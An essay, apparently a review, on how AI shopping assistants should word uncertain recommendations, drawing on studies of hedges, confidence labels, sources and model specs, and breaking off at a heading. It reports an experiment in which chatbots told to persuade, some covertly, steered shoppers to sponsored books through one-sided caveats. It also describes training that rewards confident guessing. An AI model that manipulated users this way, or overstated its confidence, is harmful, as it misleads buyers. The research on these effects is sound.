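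Readers also inferred different reasons for doubt from the two kinds of hedge. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (52%, compared with 41%). The impersonal hedge gives the right impression for Vacuum A, where the doubt comes from the evidence and even a better assistant would have the same six reviews. A shopper who blames the assistant may ask another one, which will find the same manufacturer's page.

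A few participants gave more cynical explanations, such as that the AI hedged to avoid blame or to appear more human. First-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), while impersonal ones did not. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the hedges that worked best. Kim and colleagues suspect that the first person strengthens both confident and doubtful messages. That would matter for ChatGPT, which stated a first-person preference in 79% of the audited shopping answers.

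Hedges should help more if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested this with trivia and exam questions. People read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

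That result depends on the model having a useful internal signal, which it may lack when comparing two untested vacuums. In that case, matching the wording to a meaningless number would only make the assistant sound more careful.

### Percentages, shading and labels

An assistant could also display its confidence separately from the text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions like Kim's, along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against each answer, with a score for each argument, and a fourth saw individual words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about them.

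None of the displays improved accuracy. Participants got 65.7% right with no display, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the single score, and the differences were not significant. With 48 people per group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, whereas a warning should lower it. This may be because most words in an answer have high token probabilities, so most of the paragraph is unshaded and looks verified. But in "superb on pet hair", the word "hair" would probably be unshaded however badly the vacuum cleans, because few other words could follow "pet" there.

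The diagram made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when there was no display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page, and one participant reported not checking because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". If so, the diagram made people feel they had examined the evidence without making them better at judging it. A neat table of a vacuum's pros and cons could have the same effect, especially if every entry comes from the manufacturer.

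People also disagree about what percentages measure. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. One participant thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked: "So I wouldn't need to do that".

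Readers could plausibly interpret "85% confident in Vacuum A" in several ways. If the figure means only that the answer matches its source, an assistant could attach it to advertising copied from the product page.

Warren and colleagues then ran the largest experiment on such displays, with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about snake plant care, an acceleration calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer appeared with no indicator, a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with hedged or confident wording.

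On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small difference for such different labels. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount (3.77 against 3.62), so they were also poor at spotting errors. One of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. The kind of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, but correctness had a large effect. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell further when the indicator had shown high confidence, which suggests that overconfidence harms the company if its users find out the answer was wrong.

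People may say they want confidence figures more than they use them. In a survey of 1,000 US adults by the same team, 59% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about everyday matters such as recipes or trips, and 79% thought so for health. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways respondents reported checking an answer, while looking things up online and reading the cited sources were among the most common.

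### Sources that people don't open

People may overstate how much they read an AI's sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked a link for roughly a third of the AI's answers but reported relying on the linked sources for about two thirds. Some apparently counted reading the list of links as relying on the sources. One explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI's answer, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

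This shortcut works badly when evidence is thin. If the links under a recommendation are titled "Vacuum A: 60 minutes of power for pet owners", they will match the answer because both come from the same press release.

A hedge might prompt people to open the sources. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave participants quiz answers with or without "I'm not sure". Each answer came with a source that either supported it or was unrelated. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer was hedged and 30% when it wasn't. Once they had opened it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

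That is the pattern one would hope for, but the study was a pilot with six participants, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. Across all trials, participants accepted 55% of the answers with unrelated sources. If they accepted only 16% of those they checked, they must have accepted nearly all of those they didn't check. For answers with matching sources, the same arithmetic puts acceptance of unchecked answers at about 62%. People who never opened the source shouldn't have been able to tell whether it matched, so the difference comes from either chance or a reporting error. Sohn and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and I'd treat the 70% as a reason to run a larger study.

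The larger experiment gives some support for the idea that hedges lead readers to check other sources. When a first-person hedge came before an answer, Kim's participants reported using their own web search 34% of the time, compared with 23% for the same AI's unhedged answers. It is unclear whether they also clicked the links more often, and the estimated rate was, if anything, lower for hedged answers.

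### Human advisers who admit doubt

In experiments published in 2010, Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala varied the reviewer's expertise and certainty in reviews, including restaurant reviews. Experts were more persuasive when they expressed some uncertainty, while non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded sure. The researchers argue that these combinations surprise readers, who then pay more attention to the review's arguments. The effect therefore depends on those arguments being good.

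If a shopper regards the assistant as an expert, a hedge such as "I'm not completely sure, but I'd go for Vacuum A" might make her more likely to buy A, not less. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered agreement, but the hedges they tested replaced a flat yes or no at the start of an answer. They didn't test a hedge followed by a list of attractive features, which is how a shopping answer usually looks. They also warn that someone could deliberately use expressions of uncertainty to make a model more persuasive.

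*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) describes a series of studies in which people received advice about uncertain events before predicting them. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who called one outcome more likely than another. When they had to choose between advisers, they tended to pick one who gave uncertain advice over one who gave certain advice.

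An adviser can therefore be confident about an uncertain statement. "Vacuum B is slightly more likely to satisfy you" describes the uncertainty of the outcome, whereas "I'm not sure which is better" describes the adviser's state of mind. This difference may help explain why Kim's first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system and the impersonal ones did not. However, only the first-person hedges significantly improved people's answers.

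### Caveats as a sales technique

An assistant can also steer a shopper by hedging unevenly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search engine and the rest used a chatbot running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have chosen one by chance.

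| Shopping interface | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the model to persuade. The labels and the warning then reduced the model's success by less than six points, which wasn't statistically significant. Without labels, only 22% of people noticed any bias. Shoppers evidently don't give a recommendation much less weight when the interface marks it as sponsored.

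Salvi and colleagues went through the conversations to see how the models did it. Nearly all of them praised the sponsored books lavishly. They also wrote much shorter descriptions of the other books and attached caveats and warnings to them 55 percentage points more often than to the sponsored ones. Of the eleven tactics the researchers coded, this one-sided hedging was most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book, at about 21 percentage points. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so some of the association may come from the kind of conversation in which the models used them.

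An accurate caveat can mislead when the assistant applies it to only one of the products it compares. "Vacuum B is good, though a few owners find it noisy" is a fair report of 200 reviews. But if the assistant doesn't add that Vacuum A has only six reviewers, none of whom mentioned noise either way, B looks like the riskier choice even though there is more evidence about it. This could happen without any commercial motive, because 200 reviews give a model more complaints to quote than six do.

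The experiment shows more clearly that the chatbot influenced participants than that it harmed them. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else. After learning about the sponsorship, only about 5% of them switched from keeping the book to taking the money. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. A company that used the same methods to promote its least reliable vacuum would do more harm.

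### What the shopper reads first

Shops increasingly put an AI summary above the customer reviews. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this order on 278 people, using real Amazon listings for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read the product description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews in either order, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up".

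The summaries had much more influence when they came first, and negative ones had more than positive ones. For someone with an average opinion of the product beforehand, the fitted model implies these changes in attitude:

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | down 1.5 points | down 0.6 points |
| Positive | up 0.3 points | up 0.2 points |

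Part of the difference between negative and positive summaries may come from the scale. If people already liked the products from their descriptions, they had more room to move down than up.

Customer reviews were about equally influential in either position, and when they contradicted the summary, people moved further towards the reviews. But this can only happen if people read the reviews. An assistant's answer normally replaces them, so readers may never revise their first impression.

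Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. The AI summary moved their rating more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. Wang and colleagues point out that a warning to trust AI less may have little effect on people who already believe they are ignoring it. However, participants were only imagining buying for a friend, and real Amazon summaries are rarely as uniformly negative as the altered ones.

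*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) tracked what people did in the week after ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini named a brand they hadn't recently searched for or visited, and compared it with what the same people did in earlier weeks. After a recommendation, the share who searched for the brand on Google rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. The share who visited the brand's own site rose from 3.1% to 5.5%, and the share who visited its pages at retailers rose from 0.8% to 1.8%.

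When the assistant only mentioned the brand, the increases were less than half as large: 1.8 points for searches, 1.1 for the brand's site and 0.3 for retailers. Whether the assistant recommends a product therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it names it. However, people who receive a recommendation may already have been closer to buying. To address this, Iannelli and Ai looked at similar brands that the same answers didn't name, and searches for those rose by only 0.6 points. They can't rule out that shoppers already had the named brand in mind when they asked, and they don't disclose the size of their panel. A neutral mention also isn't a hedge, so the figures don't show whether adding "probably" would have sent fewer people to retailers.

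### From medical questions to purchases

The experiments that measured accuracy used questions with known answers. Shopping differs from these in ways that affect the results, but confidence labels probably have a weak effect there too. Warren's participants trusted the gardening answers more than the medical ones, but the effect of a high or low label on perceived accuracy didn't differ detectably between gardening, mathematics and medicine. A question about vacuums is more like a gardening question than a medical one, so shoppers probably start out fairly trusting, and a label is unlikely to change that much.

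The benefit of prompting people to check is less likely to carry over to untested products. People could find the answers to the medical questions with some patience, and those without AI got 74% of them right. If a shopper responds to a hedge by searching the web for whether Vacuum A is good on pet hair, she will find the manufacturer's page and several articles that copied it. She may become more confident without learning anything new. It would be more useful for her to decide differently, for example by buying the vacuum with the longer record or choosing a shop that accepts returns. None of these experiments measured whether hedges change decisions in this way.

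Even a hedge that works perfectly may barely improve purchases when the evidence is close to a tie. In the medical experiments, people who dropped a wrong answer automatically had the right one, but a shopper who switches products may not end up with the better one. Suppose an assistant picks Vacuum A, and a hedge persuades half of the shoppers who would have bought it to buy B. With the Beta(8,2) prior, A has a 0.47 chance of being the vacuum with the higher satisfaction rate and B has a 0.53 chance. Switching therefore raises a shopper's chance of getting the better vacuum by 6 percentage points, and because only half switch, the average gain is 3 points. With the Beta(6,4) prior, the chances are 0.09 and 0.91, and the average gain is 41 points.

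This also makes overreliance difficult to recognize. Following a wrong medical answer is plainly a mistake, but buying A in a near tie is reasonable, however confident the assistant sounded. The shopper might prefer A because it is lighter, in which case she was right to follow the recommendation and the evidence about other owners' satisfaction was irrelevant. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To score it for a purchase, someone must first decide whether to judge the advice by a laboratory result, the buyer's satisfaction, or the choice she would have made if she had known how little evidence there was.

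The participants in the book study paid nothing, and those in the summary study didn't buy anything. Someone about to spend several hundred dollars might read a caveat more carefully than they did, or might want reassurance and skip it.

Shoppers also get weaker feedback than Warren's participants, who learned within minutes whether the chatbot had been right. The participants who had seen a confident error lost the most trust. A shopper who buys Vacuum A will know within a week whether it copes with cat hair, but she won't find out whether it was a better choice than Vacuum B unless she buys both. An assistant that wrongly called A "the best" can therefore keep her trust.

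## Wording a recommendation to match its evidence

A shopper rarely learns whether the vacuum she didn't buy was better, so an assistant's wording may be her only clue to how good the evidence was. The assistant is more likely to word its recommendation accurately if it first works out what it knows about each claim.

### From claims to an answer

To begin, the assistant splits its draft into separate claims and notes what kind of source supports each one. For the two vacuums, the result might look like this:

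| Claim in the draft | Best source available | Wording that the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Both vacuums are on sale | Shops' current pages | "Both are in stock" |
| A runs for 60 minutes | Manufacturer's page | "The manufacturer states 60 minutes" |
| A is superb on pet hair | Manufacturer's slogan | "I found no test of A on pet hair" |
| A suits this shopper | Her description of her flat and cat | "Would weight or noise bother you more?" |
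| A is better than B | 6 reviews against 200, no test | "B has the longer record" |

"Superb on pet hair" doesn't survive this step, because its only support comes from the company that sells the vacuum.

The assistant then chooses a form for the answer:

- A pick, if nearly every shopper with her needs would choose the same product after seeing the evidence.
- A tie, if a good test has compared the products and found no difference that matters to her. She can then buy the cheaper one.
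- A conditional pick, if the choice depends on something she knows, such as whether noise bothers her.
- A question, if the choice depends on her and there are too many conditions to list.
- No ranking, if nobody has compared the products and nothing else separates them.

One answer can combine several of these. The assistant can firmly recommend B overall while admitting that it has no basis for saying which vacuum cleans better. B had the higher estimated satisfaction rate under all four priors in the earlier calculation, and its estimate was much more precise. This also answers the objection that shoppers want a decision rather than a list of doubts.

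Next, the assistant should put each caveat beside the claim it qualifies, because a shopper who stops after two lines will miss a warning at the end. It should also apply the same standard to both products, because one-sided caveats were the tactic most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book in the experiment on chatbot persuasion.

Finally, it names the evidence that would settle the question, which for cat hair would be a carpet test of both vacuums or a report from someone who has owned both. Without that guidance, she might read forty more reviews of B, which can't settle it.

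### Four ways to recommend Vacuum B

The following answers all pick B, so they differ only in wording.

| Type of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare pick | "Go for Vacuum B. It's the best cordless vacuum for a small flat with a cat." |
| General disclaimer | The same, followed by "AI can make mistakes, so check important information before you buy." |
| Percentage | "Go for Vacuum B. I'm 53% confident that it's the better vacuum." |
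| Stated evidence | "I'd buy Vacuum B, because it has the longer record. 180 of its 200 reviewers were satisfied, and Vacuum A has only six reviews, all positive. I found no independent test of either, so I don't know which lifts more cat hair from carpet. A few owners call B noisy, and A's six reviewers don't mention noise. Buy from a shop with free returns and try it on the cat's favourite rug in the first week." |

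The unqualified recommendation is quick to read and names a sensible choice, but "the best" is a claim about every cordless vacuum on the market, and the assistant has looked at reviews of only two of them.

The disclaimer can't help a shopper tell a strong recommendation from a weak one, because it is equally true of every answer the assistant gives, including one based on twenty laboratory runs. People often object that readers ignore hedges that appear everywhere, and this is probably true of such disclaimers. A specific limit such as "only six reviews" is different because it appears only when it is true. Shoppers might still tire of specific limits after months of reading them. Kim and colleagues' participants answered only eight questions each, too few to show whether that happens.

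The percentage is honest but not very useful to the shopper. The 53% comes from one prior, and the others put B's chance anywhere from 47% to 91%. It also refers to the share of satisfied owners, but she could easily think it's about cleaning. And she can't tell whether 53% means a careful test found a near tie or nobody has tested anything. But someone can later check a thousand such percentages against outcomes, so an assistant could record one for every ranking claim and show it to shoppers who ask.

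Stating the evidence takes about eighty words, several times as many as giving the pick alone, but it gives the shopper counts she can judge for herself. Counts also avoid a known weakness of language models, which tended to describe small and large samples with the same phrase when they had to choose from a list. The answer could still mislead her because it doesn't mention that people who write reviews aren't a random sample of buyers, so she may give 180 satisfied reviewers too much weight.

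Experiments support parts of this answer. What readers saw first strongly influenced them, which favours putting the pick and its main reason at the top. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who called one outcome more likely than another, which favours "B has the longer record" over a general admission of doubt. The advice about returns, the number of limits to include and the overall length are judgements. None of the experiments, which dealt with medical questions, books or reviews, compared how these four kinds of answer affect people buying a vacuum.

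### Likelihood and evidence in other professions

Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and doctors also have to report weak evidence to people who must act on it, and all three professions have systems for separating how likely a claim is from how strong its evidence is.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies and sets rules for their analysts in a directive called ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under the directive, analysts express likelihood with fixed phrases, each tied to one of seven ranges of probability. They can separately state their confidence in the basis for a judgement. That confidence depends partly on the number and quality of their sources. To avoid confusion, analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

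The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar system. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors can combine the two into one of five confidence levels. They express likelihood on its own scale, whose ranges differ from those of the intelligence agencies:

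| Phrase | US intelligence agencies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |

Intelligence analysts would call a 60% chance "likely", but climate scientists would not. On either group's scale, the right phrase for B's chance of having more satisfied owners depends on the prior. The chance is about even under two of the four priors, "likely" under another and "very likely" under the last. If the assistant gave only the phrase, the user couldn't tell that it depended on the assistant's assumptions about vacuums.

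Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they lack knowledge, but to describe the evidence and agreement instead. An assistant could likewise say "about even" only when a good test has found no difference, and "nobody has compared them" when there is no test.

Many panels that write clinical guidelines use a method called GRADE, which, unlike the other two systems, separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. Panels rate the certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, then decide whether to make a strong or conditional recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if, for example, the patient may die without it. It makes a conditional recommendation when well-informed patients would reasonably make different choices, which is also a good test of whether a shopper needs a conditional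 pick.

GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating apply well to reviews. Panels lower it when a sample is too small for a precise estimate (A has six reviewers), when bias is likely (satisfied owners may write more reviews), and when the evidence is indirect (the reviews measure satisfaction, but she asked about cat hair). They also lower it when results are inconsistent or when unfavourable studies seem to have gone unpublished (a shop that hides bad reviews would create the same problem).

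These systems confuse even professionals. A National Intelligence University (2024) critique, based on information up to April 2019, reports that agencies used different criteria for confidence levels, that analysts seemed to default to "moderate", and that senior readers struggled to understand the levels. ODNI's rule about separate sentences did not end the confusion. In climate science, Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that authors applied the IPCC's scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. The IPCC nevertheless kept the 2010 approach for its Sixth Assessment Report.

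National Intelligence University considers it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and to have "low confidence" in that judgement. The earlier claim that Vacuum A very likely picks up crumbs is still reasonable despite the poor evidence about A, because it rests on knowledge of vacuums in general. Giving that reason works better than giving a confidence level, since anyone can make sense of "almost certainly, because nearly every vacuum does" but not of "almost certainly, with low confidence".

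The structure of these systems therefore suits shopping recommendations better than their vocabulary does. ODNI tells analysts to put the main message first, to name developments that would change their judgement, and not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state overwhelming findings as plain facts, so that the remaining qualifiers stand out. An assistant can follow this advice without using a special scale.

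An assistant with six reviews can just say "six reviews", which is shorter than "limited evidence" and tells the shopper more. Shoppers have no table to look up what a phrase like "limited evidence" means. Climate scientists need such a term because they have to summarize hundreds of studies.

### The "tests prove" rule

An assistant can also exaggerate its evidence without stating any confidence, by writing "tests show" or "experts recommend". US law already covers such phrases in advertisements. In a policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) says it expects a firm that advertises with "tests prove", "doctors recommend" or "studies show" to have at least the level of support it claims. If an advertisement mentions no particular kind of support, the firm still needs a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim, including an implied one.

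The rule is easy to apply to an assistant's draft because each phrase needs a specific kind of source. "Tests show" requires a test, and "owners say" requires more than one owner. The test must also match the claim. According to *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, advertisers should tailor their tests to the specific claim. If the manufacturer timed Vacuum A at its lowest power setting, that test doesn't support "60 minutes on carpet".

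The FTC also requires firms to have this support before they make the claim. A firm that had none has broken the law even if later evidence proves the claim true, although the FTC says a complaint is often inappropriate in that case. Accuracy scores miss this failing. If an assistant calls Vacuum A the best based on six reviews and a laboratory later ranks A first, the recommendation counts as accurate even though the assistant lacked support for it at the time.

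The policy binds advertisers and their agencies. It isn't clear that an independent assistant with no stake in the sale counts as either, but a shop's own assistant comes much closer. The pressure to exaggerate is also greatest for a shop's assistant, because the shop gains when it sounds sure. Returns reduce that gain for faults the buyer will notice quickly, such as noise, but not for a battery that fades in its third year. Wording guidelines won't remove this incentive, so for sellers' assistants an enforceable rule probably matters more than advice on style.

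### When another search or question is worth it

Instead of describing thin evidence well, an assistant can sometimes get more. Among the factors the FTC uses to decide what counts as a reasonable basis are the consequences of a false claim and the cost of getting evidence. The same factors show whether a shopper should wait for another search:

value of a search = chance that it finds something × increase in the chance of choosing right × cost of choosing wrong

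Suppose both vacuums cost $300, and buying the one that cleans worse would cost her $60 in value. With the Beta(8,2) prior, she has a 0.50 chance of choosing the better one from the reviews. A laboratory test that identifies the better one 90% of the time would be worth (0.90 − 0.50) × $60 = $24. But most such products have no test, so suppose only one search in twenty finds one. The search is then worth 0.05 × $24 = $1.20.

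If the shopper's time is worth $20 an hour, spending five minutes searching would cost her $1.67, slightly more than the search is worth. Waiting twenty seconds for the assistant to search would cost her about $0.11, so the assistant should search before it answers. For a $30 handheld vacuum, where a mistake would cost $6, the assistant's search is worth $0.12, barely more than the wait costs.

Asking the shopper a question can be worth far more. Suppose A is heavier, B is louder, and the assistant doesn't know which she would mind more. A guess has a 0.5 chance of matching her to the right vacuum. Asking raises that chance to nearly 1, which is worth about 0.5 × $60 = $30 for ten seconds of typing. But a question is worth nothing if every answer leads to the same pick, such as a question about her budget when both vacuums cost $300.

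Free returns lower the cost of a mistake only if she can notice it. If she can send back a vacuum that is too loud, a wrong guess might cost her $15 in trouble instead of $60, so the question is worth $7.50. Returns don't change the value of the laboratory test, because she can't tell from using one vacuum that the other cleans better.

Checking for a safety problem can be worthwhile even when the chance of finding one is very small. Suppose one cordless vacuum in 500 has been recalled for a faulty battery, and a recalled vacuum has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire that does $500,000 of harm. Checking an official recall list is then worth $500,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/500 = $1, about nine times the cost of a twenty-second wait. The assistant should check even if the shopper never mentions safety. Similarly, Kelley Drye notes that in advertising law, health and safety claims generally need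 stronger support than other claims.

All the dollar figures and probabilities here are assumptions, except the 0.50. An assistant could replace the assumed chance of finding a test with how often it has found one in each product category, and so learn where searching is usually a waste of time.

### What developers' published rules require

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and the current ones deal with uncertainty in general terms. OpenAI released a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, and describes it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five main values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

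Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under OpenAI's Spec, a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, but it can take a side when someone asks it to. "Which vacuum should I buy?" is such a request, so the Spec leaves room for a clear pick. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

The strength of these rules matters as much as their content, because a shop that builds an assistant on OpenAI's models can change some of them. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz listed the levels of the February 2025 version, in which "Do not lie" was a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction, and he found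 the overall hierarchy basically unchanged in the new version. Under the 2025 levels, a shop that told its assistant to sound enthusiastic might have ended up with fewer admissions of doubt without asking for a false statement.

The October 2025 version contained a rule that applies more directly to sellers. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant must never steer users to pursue its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. Leaving out that A has only six reviews would conceal a relevant fact. But the rule covered the assistant's own agenda, and the wish to sell A is arguably the shop's. OpenAI separately said that in its own product, ChatGPT, the assistant must not let third parties introduce biases or omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

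Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which means acknowledging uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude therefore shouldn't hedge everything for safety, because that would convey too little confidence. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

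These rules leave the assistant to decide which uncertainty to mention. An assistant that says "I'm fairly confident in Vacuum B" could be truthfully reporting its internal state and still leave the shopper unaware that no one has tested the vacuum.

### Advisers that show their reasons

Some researchers have tried building transparency into the software instead of relying on the model's wording. *Cleo* (Schott, Hienert and Lattenkamp, 2026) presents a chatbot that helps people choose a laptop from a catalogue of 3,638. A language model turns the shopper's request into requirements, such as a dedicated graphics chip for video editing. An ordinary program then ranks the laptops. It removes those with the wrong brand or type of graphics chip and adds up penalties for missing the desired price, memory, storage or screen size. The laptop with the lowest total comes first, and the shopper can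 open a table of the penalties. The language model describes the results.

This prevents a persuasive product description from changing the ranking, so the invented clinical trial in Chu and Hou's experiment would have had no effect on it. But the text can still disagree with the ranking. In one published example, the program gave a laptop that exceeded the budget a penalty of 0.58 and one with too little storage a penalty of 0.97, so the more expensive laptop ranked higher. The language model's written comparison of what appear to be the same two laptops recommended the cheaper one.

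Cleo also shows how well a product fits the request, not how good the evidence about it is. That works for memory and screen size, which a specification sheet can establish. If someone adapted Cleo to vacuums, it could rank A and B by weight and price, but it would have no figure for how well either picks up cat hair. Cleo breaks ties partly by customer rating, which would favour A's perfect score unless it also accounted for the number of reviews.

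*Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) reports a study in which seven people in the UK tried a laptop adviser while thinking aloud. Six said they would use or try such an adviser, and four of them mentioned saving time or effort, which supports the view that shoppers want help reaching a decision. The explanation of the ranking caused the most severe problem, and four of the seven had difficulty with it. One asked, "why is the price penalty given as 34%?" The same person was confused when a laptop lost points for storage, a requirement the program had inferred and nobody had asked for.

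The participants reacted better to plain signs of honesty. One valued the cited sources, and another liked that the chatbot didn't praise the choice. Two worried that a commercial version would steer them towards more expensive laptops. Seven people are enough to find confusing features but not to measure how common these reactions are. Still, the trouble with the penalties is a good reason to tell a shopper that a laptop is "about £100 over your budget" instead of showing the program's internal number.

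Another prototype, U-Lens, picks out the uncertain passages most worth checking in long AI answers, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests what to do about it. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it after watching 12 people read AI-written biographies and explanations. Readers often couldn't decide which passages to doubt, and both very specific details and vague statements made them suspicious.

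Eighteen people checked text using both U-Lens and a version that showed only confidence cues, with a limited budget for checking. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The study didn't involve shopping, but the result supports attaching a reason and a next step to each doubt. For Vacuum A's runtime, an assistant could write, "This is the manufacturer's figure, possibly at the lowest power setting. You could look for an owner who has timed it on carpet."

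## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to express uncertainty, which changes the model itself, unlike wording rules and ranking software. The effect lasts longer than that of steering the model's internal confidence signals while it writes. This training has to counteract the effects of earlier training, which tends to reward firm answers.

### Why ordinary training favours firm answers

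In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would make mistakes about arbitrary facts even if every document were accurate. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect it to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The weight of a vacuum from a small manufacturer is probably a fact of this kind.

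Later stages of training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it guesses whenever it has a chance of being right. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model will tend to keep one that guesses.

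With the Beta(8,2) prior, Vacuum B has a 0.53 chance of satisfying a larger share of its buyers than Vacuum A. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, picking B scores 0.53 points on average, while declining to rank the two scores zero. The pick scores the same whether the model calls B "slightly ahead" or "by far the best". Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher on average than declining whenever the search finds no test comparing the vacuums.

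Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it must be to answer, and deducting points for errors to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (they print 2, but their formula gives 3). Picking B would then lose 0.88 points on average, so the model should decline.

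Human judgements can push in the same direction. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict their preferences, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how five reward models score answers that express uncertainty. Ideally, a wrong answer should score higher when it expresses uncertainty. On a set of mathematics questions, this happened for only 0.7% of wrong answers with one of the models, Skywork-Llama-8B. That model also scored a correct but uncertain answer above a wrong answer stated without uncertainty only 26.5% of the time.

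Another reward model preferred the uncertain version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on one set of questions, so the bias isn't universal. The bias also seems fixable, since an adjustment inside Skywork-Llama-8B raised its two figures to 60% and 68%.

### A reward that makes honesty pay

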